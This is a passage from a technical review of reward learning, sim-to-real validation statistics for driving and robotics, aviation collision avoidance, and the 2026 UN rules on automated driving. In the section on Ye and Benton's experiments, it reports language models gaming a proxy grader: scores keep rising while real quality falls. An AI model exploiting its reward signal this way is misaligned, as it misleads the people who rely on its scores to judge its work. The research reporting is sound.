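ReQueST, an earlier method, avoids this by asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour. Developers first train a world model on recordings of past trips, which need no scores. Software then uses the world model to generate short imagined trips, choosing those for which a person's judgement should be most informative. The person judges them, the reward model learns from the answers, and the software generates a new set. Each round takes a lot of computation, so the person has to stay available for a long time.

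*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rounds with a single session. Its method, DROPJ, also starts with a world model trained on recordings. A person then drives inside that model for a few minutes, as in a computer game, and deliberately includes dangerous driving. Next, people compare pairs of short clips from this session, saying whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer. The reward model learns from these answers. When the car drives, it uses the world model to simulate many possible sequences of actions, starts the one with the highest predicted reward, and soon plans again.

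The reason a person gives for preferring one clip affects how strongly the reward model learns from the comparison. If one clip is better simply because the car covers more distance, the target might be a 75% probability that a person prefers it. If the other clip is unsafe, the target might be 100%. In the standard model of preferences, a clip whose total reward is higher by $\Delta$ has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ of being preferred. A $\Delta$ of about 1.1 gives 75%, but no finite $\Delta$ gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

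This gives safety more weight, but it doesn't guarantee the car will be safe. With only one safety question, two unsafe clips count as equally unsafe, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a collision. A version with several safety reasons, ranked by severity, can capture that difference. The car also picks the best of many imagined futures, so it tends to favour those where the world model is too optimistic. Planning again after a few steps limits how far the car follows such an error, but may be too late if the error concerns the next second.

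Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on a car-racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in the original game, where an agent has to leave the road and hit things to learn not to. With DROPJ, those mistakes happen in the world model. Letting a person drive in the world model took much less computation than other ways of generating clips and sometimes led to better driving. Asking users to give safety reasons could make the driving significantly safer, but in some cases it also made it slower or less safe in another way.

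The "real world" in these experiments was a game, so they show that a policy trained in a learned copy of a game can work in the original. Getting a policy to work on a real street is much harder. The world model for the harder version took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster. Training also requires recordings of some failures, because the model can't predict the results of mistakes that are missing from its data. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging harmless failures, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers or a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain. The policy then learns from simulated collisions with foam, and the developers have to assume that these are similar enough to collisions with a wall.

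### Updating the proxy during training

A reward model learns from people's judgements of one set of behaviour, but training a system with it then changes that behaviour. The obvious remedy is to ask the people for more judgements, if they have time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how few expert judgements would be enough.

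Researchers trained one small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI safety research. The proxy was a copy of each model that graded the model's work. The "expert" was a stronger language model that wrote detailed comments and gave a score. At intervals during training, the researchers collected new expert comments on each model's latest work and used them to update its grader. They measured success by how much this method recovered of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

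| Source of the training score | Stories: improvement recovered | Research plans: improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grader never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Expert comments turned into written marking instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on expert comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

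Even the 8% and 39% depended on the expert, because Ye and Benton used the expert to detect when quality began to fall and stopped training there. Without that check, the proxy score would have kept rising while quality fell. The decline began at different points in different runs, so a developer couldn't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run, and it was also hard to reverse. With written marking instructions, later updates did little, and most of the expert judgements were used to check for decline and choose between versions of the instructions.

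The experiments suggest when a proxy can usefully supplement a small amount of expert judgement. The proxy has to agree with the expert to some extent at the start, which the ungraded difference between 8% and 39% may reflect. It also has to be able to learn what the expert knows. Retraining the grader worked much better than giving it instructions, and a grader trained only on the expert's scores, without the comments, became unreliable sooner. Finally, the expert has to judge the model's current outputs, because old judgements provide little information about a new way of earning marks.

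A human expert might give shorter or less consistent comments than a language model, so the savings could be smaller. The grader can also only become as good as the expert, no matter how many times it is updated. The expert's score was itself a proxy, and training directly on it eventually made the models produce nearly the same thing every time, so Ye and Benton had to stop the training by hand. For a braking system, comments from experienced drivers could correct a score that ignores the car behind, but would not reveal a danger that the drivers had overlooked.

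### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is an aviation safety system that its developers optimised in simulation and then got accepted for real aircraft. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, onboard equipment tells the pilots to climb or descend. For decades, this equipment followed rules that engineers had written by hand. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X as its successor for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a computer calculates the new system's advice.

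The developers used recordings from air-traffic radar to build statistical models of how aircraft turn, climb and change speed. Near-collisions are rare in these recordings, so they used the models to generate many realistic flight paths that brought two aircraft close together.

To calculate the advice, the developers described each encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed and the time left before they pass. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small penalties to alerting the pilots or reversing earlier advice. A computer worked backwards from the moment of passing to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of numbers, and stored it in a table. The developers tested the table on the simulated encounters, adjusted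 the penalties where the advice was poor, and then flew the system in real aircraft. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe approved a version for large aircraft in 2018.

The flight tests could show that the equipment tracked other aircraft correctly and gave the expected advice, but collisions are far too rare for the tests to show a lower collision rate. The case for ACAS X therefore rests mainly on simulation, but several things make that simulation unusually trustworthy. A few numbers describe most of what matters, and the physics of climbing and descending is well understood. Radar recordings show how aircraft fly in ordinary traffic and how common each pattern is. The proxy is very close to the true objective, since two aircraft can't collide without first coming within those distances. The model that produced the table was also much simpler than the one used to test it,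 so the table had less opportunity to exploit errors in the test. Adjusting the penalties after each test partly restored that opportunity.

City driving has plenty of recordings and simple physics for stopping distances, but a short list of numbers can't describe a junction with cyclists, parked vans and a child looking the other way. A driver also has to guess what a pedestrian will do, whereas two aircraft with this equipment can coordinate their advice by radio so that one climbs while the other descends. Emergency braking behind another car on a motorway is much closer to the aircraft case, so developers can reasonably rely on simulation more for that than for the rest of the journey.

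Medicine varies just as much. In insulin dosing, a few measurements describe much of the patient's immediate condition, and a sensor can report blood sugar every few minutes. Researchers can also use a simulator based on one that the US drug regulator has approved. Meals, exercise and illness still make patients harder to predict than aircraft. For sepsis or cancer, nobody can yet calculate how a particular patient would respond to each possible treatment, so there is no equivalent of the table ACAS X uses.

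## How can the substitute be checked against reality before deployment?

Developers need evidence of how a system will perform in reality before they release it, however they train it. They can usually run only a few dozen or a few hundred real trials, far fewer than in simulation. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to claim about the system.

Suppose three braking policies pass 98%, 96% and 94% of their simulated cases, and 90%, 80% and 70% of the same cases on a test track. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and its scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the track scores. But it understates every policy's failure rate by a factor of five. A team could safely use this simulator to choose a policy, but not to tell a customer that the best one works 98% of the time.

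| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| This version is better than the last one | Several versions that the team has ranked both in simulation and in reality |
| It succeeds in at least 80% of ordinary cases | A random sample of cases run both ways |
| We have looked hard for serious faults | Real trials of the cases that seem most likely to fail |
| Cut-ins cause fewer than one crash in 10 million drives | Simulated crashes, weighted by how often cut-ins happen on real roads |
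| The next update will stay within a limit on harm | Recordings of the current version in use |

### Correlation and rank agreement

Among the measures that Aljalbout and colleagues describe is the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all the policies, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

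It equals 1 for the three braking policies. If it were near zero, a higher simulated score would be no reason to expect a better policy, and developers would have to test every change on the real machine.

*Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks (first, second, third) instead of their scores. It treats all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike, even though swapping policies with success rates of 80% and 79% does little harm, while swapping policies at 80% and 50% could be disastrous. The *mean maximum rank violation* accounts for the size of these gaps. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Lower is better, and zero means that the order is right.

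*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports these measures for robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers compared five of these models on nine tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. They ran 11,800 trials in three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. The table gives the rank correlation between results in each simulator and on the real arm.

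| What they changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting or blur | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of the objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed and no better than chance when the appearance changed, so a single figure for a simulator can hide large differences between types of change. REALM had the best average, at 0.70. But a developer who only wanted to pick the best policy would have done equally well with VLA-Arena, because both simulators put the same policy first under all four changes. In reality, that policy came first under three of them and second under the other.

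Five policies are very few for this purpose, because two unrelated rankings of five have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain. Each real success rate comes from about 45 trials, so chance could easily reverse the order of two policies that are a few percentage points apart.

A simulator can also mislead developers about what to fix. Unfamiliar objects lowered the real robots' success rates the most, followed by changes in position, wording and appearance. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, changes in position lowered success rates the most, so a team relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness first.

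Letting the policies practise in REALM before the test raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM predicted which changes do the most damage less accurately than it did with no practice, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks so much that a change in wording no longer affected them. The researchers compared the different amounts of practice using the same real results, so part of the gain at ten may be luck.

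### Replaying recorded actions

Correlation and rank agreement require several policies that have already run in reality. *Offline replay error* requires only recordings. A team records a test car's brake commands, along with its position and speed, and then gives the same commands to the simulated car. If $s_t$ is the car's state at time step $t$, the error over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2.$$

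This test checks whether the simulated car moves like the real one when both receive the same commands. It evaluates the simulator, whereas the replay tests evaluate driving planners.

If the real car took 14 metres to stop and the simulated car takes 12.3 on the same recorded commands, the simulator has the wrong friction, brakes or weight. A small error is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the replay covers only the manoeuvres in the recording. The replay also doesn't test perception, because the simulated car brakes on a recorded command, whether or not the simulated images would have led the software to brake.

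### Correcting the simulated average

Neither correlation nor replay error gives a success rate, but a team can estimate one with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. In a typical use, people classify a small sample of galaxy images, a program classifies all of them, and the sample shows how far off the program's totals are.

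For a simulator, the reliable measurements come from paired tests. Let $f$ be a result in simulation and $y$ the result of the same case in reality. With $N$ simulated runs and a further $n$ pairs, the estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average difference between reality and simulation in the pairs. Suppose a braking policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs, and the team then runs 50 other cases both ways:

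| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality succeeds** | 39 | 1 |
| **Reality fails** | 5 | 5 |

Of these 50 cases, 40 succeed in reality (80%) and 44 in simulation (88%), so the simulation overestimates the success rate by 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from the 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%.

Starting with the real trials gives the same answer. Their success rate was 80%, but the simulated success rate was 2 points lower on those 50 cases than on the 1,000, which suggests that the 50 were slightly harder than usual. Adding the 2 points gives 82%. The simulator therefore only corrects for an unlucky draw of cases.

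The uncertainty falls less than the 1,000 runs might suggest. Reality and simulation disagreed in 6 of the 50 pairs, or 12%, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.12-0.08^2}{50}}\approx 0.049.$$

Combining the simulator with the 50 real trials gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the real trials alone. Without a simulator, the team would have needed about 68 real trials to reach the same precision. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 72% to 92%.

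Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only to 4.8 points. If the simulated and real results had disagreed in 10 pairs instead of 6, with the same totals, the standard error would have been 6.3 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

The method requires the pairs and the simulated runs to be random samples of the same kind of case, but it does not require an accurate simulator. If the team ran its 50 real trials only on dry days because the track was closed in the rain, the correction would apply only to dry days, and the team could not detect the problem from the calculation.

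### What robot trials gained from simulation

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on robot arms that pick up objects. The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each to repeat every real trial in simulation. Their version of the method, SureSim, produces confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

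One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and up to 700 more simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken about 80 real trials, so simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly a quarter.

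For a general-purpose policy called $\pi_0$, the saving depended heavily on which starting positions were included. With all four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved just over 20% of the trials. Without the fourth, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The fourth position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, and much of the correlation had come from the difference in difficulty between it and the other three. Among those easier positions, the simulated results did not predict which objects the real arm would drop.

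Badithela and colleagues also found ways to raise the correlation without more real trials. A tiny difference in where a robot starts can decide whether its attempt succeeds, so they paired each real attempt with the average of 20 simulated ones from slightly different starting points.

Their guarantee assumes random draws from a single population, a condition the experiment met only approximately. They took the additional simulated objects from an existing library and filtered them to resemble the real ones. They note that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

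*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain for a later policy, $\pi_{0.5}$. Three sets of 20 real grasping trials gave success rates between 55% and 75%. Correcting these estimates with paired simulations reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6 and left all three close to the 65% found in a larger real sample.

The published pairs do not explain such a large gain. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60. With 20 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the formula above gives a standard error of about 12 points, slightly worse than the 10 points from the real trials alone. The three corrected estimates may have fallen close together by chance.

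### Giving the simulator less weight

Subtracting the full simulated result can do harm when simulation is a poor guide. *Control variates*, an older statistical technique, avoid this by multiplying the simulated results by a weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta f_i)+\beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j.$$

Here $k$ is the number of simulated runs outside the pairs. With $\beta=1$ this is the earlier formula, and with $\beta=0$ it ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of $\beta$ the variance is

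$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across cases. In the braking example $\rho$ is about 0.58 and the best $\beta$ is about 0.69. The estimate becomes 81.4% and the standard error 4.6 points, which is worth about 74 real trials instead of 68.

This correlation is not the one that compares policies. A simulator can rank five policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting which cases any one of them will fail. With 50 pairs and unlimited simulation, the formula gives these limits:

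| Correlation across cases | Real trials that would do as well |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 263 |
| 0.99 | about 2,500 |

The benefit is small until the correlation is high, then rises steeply. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, ran the same driving policy on the road and in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For 138 real events at intersections, they compared how close the car came to another vehicle on the road and in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated events cut the variance by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events to reach the same variance.

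Part of the reason may be that the simulator started from recordings of the same events, so the other vehicles were already in roughly the right places. The measure is also an average over ordinary driving, and even a very precise average of a car's closest distance doesn't show how often that distance falls to zero. Luo and colleagues say that rare and extreme outcomes need separate methods. They also say that their calculation assumes a random sample of events, whereas companies tend to collect the interesting ones.

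They had much less success with a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded speed. Its real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07 over 200 pairs. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the 50 pairs used for training could not also count towards the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

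Using a small sample to estimate the correlation as well as the average carries a further risk. Badithela and colleagues tested the control-variate intervals in an experiment where a second simulator stood in for reality, which gave them a good approximation of the right answer. As they added simulated runs, the intervals could contain that answer less often. SureSim's guarantee holds for any sample size. At confidence levels above 90%, SureSim still gave narrower intervals than the "real" trials alone, but control variates no longer did.

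### Choosing which cases to run for real

Random sampling is right for estimating an average, but when the aim is to find faults and only a few trials are possible, it wastes most of them. If a policy fails in 5% of cases, 40 random trials will produce about two failures, possibly of the same kind.

Running only the cases that failed in simulation isn't a good alternative, because some will be false alarms and none will reveal a fault that the simulator hides. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose cases in batches instead. They start with a few trials on the target system and train a model to predict how badly the system will do in other cases. They adjust the predictions using simulated results for similar cases, giving the simulated results less weight if they are unrelated to those from the target system.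 They then pick a varied batch of cases that seem likely to fail, favouring kinds they haven't tried yet. They run the batch on the target system, retrain the model on the results and choose again.

On a real four-legged robot, they ran 10 random trials followed by 20 chosen ones. About 60% of the cases their method chose were failures and about 20% were severe failures, compared with 50% and none for an earlier method. These figures are averages over only two repetitions. In a driving task, about a third of the chosen cases were failures, compared with just over a fifth of random ones. The target system in that task was itself a closed-loop simulation, and the substitute was replay.

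The substitute helped more when it closely matched the target system in failure cases. In one task, a vision system detected vehicles in real road images, and the substitute was a computer-generated copy of the same scenes. With the copies, 24% of the chosen cases were failures, compared with 14–17% without them. In the driving task, the correlation between the simulator and the target system was about 0.15 in the regions where the car failed, and replay added little. Developers who measure correlation over all their cases may therefore overestimate how much a simulator will help them find failures.

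### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

A search for failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the searcher picks cases that are likely to fail. If a third of those cases fail, the rate in ordinary use could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Developers can estimate that rate with *importance sampling* if they know how much more common each kind of case is in the test than in use.

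Let $q(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the simulation and $p(x)$ its probability on real roads. If $c_i$ is 1 when simulated drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate over $n$ drives is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 real drives. A team puts such a cut-in into half of its 10,000 simulated drives and gets 50 crashes, all after cut-ins. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. The weights of the 50 crashes add up to 1/1,000, and dividing that by the 10,000 drives gives an estimated rate of one crash per 10 million drives. If cut-ins were only as frequent in simulation as on real roads, the team would need about 500 million simulated drives to see 50 such crashes.

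The random error is also small. With 50 crashes, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. But that figure assumes the frequency of cut-ins is correct. If cut-ins are really three times as common, these crashes are too, and the rate is three per 10 million drives. More simulation would reduce the standard error but wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the team entered the frequency by hand.

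To check it, someone has to count dangerous cut-ins on real roads. This is much easier than counting crashes, because in this example the cut-ins are 100 times as common as the crashes they cause, and they can be counted without anyone getting hurt. The count can also come from recordings of human drivers, if other drivers treat the automated car the same way. Even so, a million recorded drives would contain only about 10 dangerous cut-ins.

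The estimate also relies on the simulator's 1% chance that a cut-in ends in a crash. A team can run paired tests by staging some cut-ins on a track and comparing the closest distances with those in the simulator, but confirming a 1% crash rate directly would take hundreds of staged cut-ins.

Crashes with other causes need their own evidence. The 5,000 simulated drives without a cut-in had no crashes, but by the zero-failure calculation this shows only that the rate in such drives is below about 1 in 1,700. The estimate also omits any danger that the simulation never includes, however common it is in reality.

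Developers usually can't list every dangerous situation in advance, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them automatically. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding cars in a simulation to behave dangerously at critical moments and normally otherwise. They removed uneventful moments from the training data because there were so many that the simulated drivers couldn't learn effectively from the few useful ones. They also recorded how unlikely each dangerous action was in a model of ordinary driving so they could weight the resulting crashes correctly. They tested a real automated car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

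Even with the speed-up, the estimate depends on the traffic model. Badithela and colleagues raise this objection to importance sampling for self-driving cars in general, because the real mix of situations is hard to model and errors in the model bias the result. The objection also applies to later estimates that rely on simulated traffic, such as Autoware's crash rate.

### Testing one software update after another

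A company can apply the same weighting to a new policy instead of a new mix of traffic. If it already uses an acceptable policy, it can estimate from its recordings how a replacement would have performed, without letting the replacement drive.

Suppose the current policy chooses at random between gentle braking (80% of the time) and hard braking (20%) in a certain situation, and the replacement would use 60% and 40%. In 100 recorded trips, 4 of the 80 with gentle braking and 2 of the 20 with hard braking ended in a harmful event. The replacement would brake gently 0.75 times as often and hard twice as often, so its expected number of harmful events is $4\times0.75+2\times2=7$, compared with the 6 recorded under the current policy.

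*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) introduces a test based on this idea, called Dejavu. Developers train a candidate in a simulator, and Dejavu approves it only if the weighted recordings show that its average harm is below a set limit. Developers must not use those recordings to train or choose the candidate. If the simulator is poor, more candidates will fail or need more recordings, but the chance of approving an unsafe one doesn't rise.

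Developers naturally want to look at the results as recordings arrive and stop once the candidate passes. With an ordinary statistical test this is cheating, since anyone who looks often enough will eventually see a lucky streak. Dejavu avoids the problem by treating the recordings as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with capital $K_0=1$ and bets before each trip that its weighted harm $Y_n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, will be below the limit $m$. With a stake of $\lambda_n$, the capital becomes

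$$K_n=K_{n-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\bigr).$$

If the candidate's true average harm is at or above the limit, these bets are at best fair. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays or when the team checks the capital. A team that accepts a 5% risk of approving a candidate that fails the limit can therefore approve the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20.

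Repeated updates create a second problem. A 5% risk of wrongly approving each of 20 unsafe updates gives a 64% chance of approving at least one. Dejavu caps the total risk over the product's life and divides it among the tests in shrinking portions (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) that never add up to more than the total. When a candidate passes, its portion carries over to later tests, so a run of successful updates doesn't make the test impossibly strict.

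Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, including a simulated runner with a speed limit and a robot that had to avoid hazards. They set the total risk at 10%, including the risk that the first policy was unsafe, and deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu met its safety guarantee in every task and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. Learning directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit. The "real" environment was itself a simulator in every task, so the results support the mathematics but don't show that its assumptions hold on a real road.

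Some of those assumptions are hard to meet. For example, the current policy must sometimes take each action that the replacement would take. Many driving programs always respond to the same situation in the same way, so their recordings contain no evidence about any other response. The weights also multiply over a trip. If the replacement is twice as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the trip has a weight of about a million, and a few such trips can outweigh all the others. Updates therefore have to be small. After each approved update, the company has to collect new recordings, because the old ones came from a policy no longer in use.

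The test is most practical for frequent, minor harms, such as unnecessary hard braking. If the limit is one crash per 10 million trips, even the zero-failure calculation requires about 30 million trips without a crash, and Dejavu requires more. The test also assumes that the environment stays the same. A new road layout or the first snow of winter could make an approved policy unsafe even if the original test was correct.

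## What evidence do regulators require, and what is left to check in use?

A manufacturer that submits simulated results to a regulator built the simulator, chose the cases and wants to sell the product. The regulator often can't rerun the cases. The manufacturer therefore has to state what claim the results support, show that simulation and physical tests agree on some of the cases, and explain why they should also agree on the cases it only simulated.

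The hardest part of validating a simulation is usually justifying its use beyond the conditions that were physically tested. Suppose a manufacturer compares simulated and real braking at 30, 50 and 70 km/h on a dry track, then submits simulated results for 60 km/h on dry and wet roads. The dry result is fairly safe to accept because 60 km/h lies between tested speeds. The wet result depends on how the simulation models tyres on a wet road, which none of the comparisons checked. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the UN's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving recommend both physical comparisons and a justification for going beyond them.

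Even a well-supported result is evidence only for a particular claim. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual procedure allows idealised perception, meaning the simulated car can be given information its sensors would normally have to gather. The results can count towards a rating, but they don't show that the car would detect a pedestrian in the rain.

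### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules, adopted two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

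GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the main requirements of the global regulation. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, or company-wide procedures for finding and handling risks. It must test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. It must also write a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

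The three kinds of test compensate for one another's weaknesses. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations, track tests can check some of them with real brakes and sensors, and road tests include unscripted traffic. None of them can directly measure a very low rate of fatal crashes.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. In a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a known list of tests. It also leaves more to the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

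The rules require simulated test environments to be credible. The UN's earlier guidelines divide credibility into five properties: what the simulation can represent, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its code and data are correct, whether its users have suitable training and procedures, and whether it fits the purpose. A simulator that accurately models tyres on dry roads could still be unfit to support a claim about ice. An amendment of June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and software used with it). This should reveal when a claim about wet roads is based on dry-road comparisons, but manufacturers can document only the limitations they know about.

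Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. In an April 2026 proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained that these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. A virtual test can reveal that a manufacturer reported only its best results, but it will repeat any error in the tyre model if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator.

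### Where the rules apply

Under both sets of rules, national authorities still have to issue approvals before driverless cars can go on the road, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

After the forum adopted Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries of the text on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had reported that it would take effect in about a month, but an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January 2027.

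The United States, China, the European Union and nine other members approved Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs. Three members abstained. The regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin this process, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

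The US regulator has started work on voluntary guidance. A notice of 31 July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, invites comments for a year on possible chapters about safety cases, validation and remote assistance. The remote assistance chapter would cover people like the assistant in the Waymo school-bus case.

### Qualifying the simulator

A requirement for a credible simulator does not specify how an assessor should judge one. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, called for a common qualification process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published one, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, with a Warwick professor as one of the two project leaders. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard qualifies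 a simulator at three levels: performance, development and usage.

For the braking simulator, an assessor checking performance would want to know whether the simulated car stops where the real one does. Questions about development cover how the team built the simulator, for example whether the team can trace the friction values to measurements and knows which version produced each result. Questions about usage cover the people running it. If an engineer applies a sound dry-road simulator to an icy road, the result will be bad, and the assessor could not detect this from the stopping distances or the development records.

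The document can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It qualifies only the simulator, so a car could still fail every test run in it.

PAS stands for "publicly available specification". ISO issues these when a need is urgent, and must convert or withdraw each one within a limited time. A policy manager at the driving company Wayve, which contributed to the document, welcomed it but hoped it would come to cover the latest advances in simulation. A learned world model, for instance, has no friction setting that an assessor could compare with a measurement.

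### Medical models and the cost of a wrong decision

Medicine has a clearer rule for how much evidence a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set it out in V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices. "V&V" stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe reality well enough.

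The developer first states the question to be answered and the model's *context of use*, meaning its exact role in answering that question. The model's risk depends on how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for more demanding checks, which might include more test samples, a wider range of conditions or a closer match between the test and the intended use.

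Suppose a company simulates the stresses in a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. If it uses the simulation only to choose which sizes to test in the laboratory, those tests can still catch an error. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, an error could lead to a patient receiving a stent that breaks. The simulation is equally accurate in both cases, but the second use calls for much stronger evidence of that accuracy.

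The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this approach in its November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not models that consist purely of machine learning. It distinguishes a model's agreement with the data used to tune it from validation against independent data.

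An earlier FDA decision illustrates context of use. In 2008, the agency accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for some insulin-dosing systems. The simulator didn't have to predict what would happen to every patient at home, because human trials could still catch mistakes afterwards.

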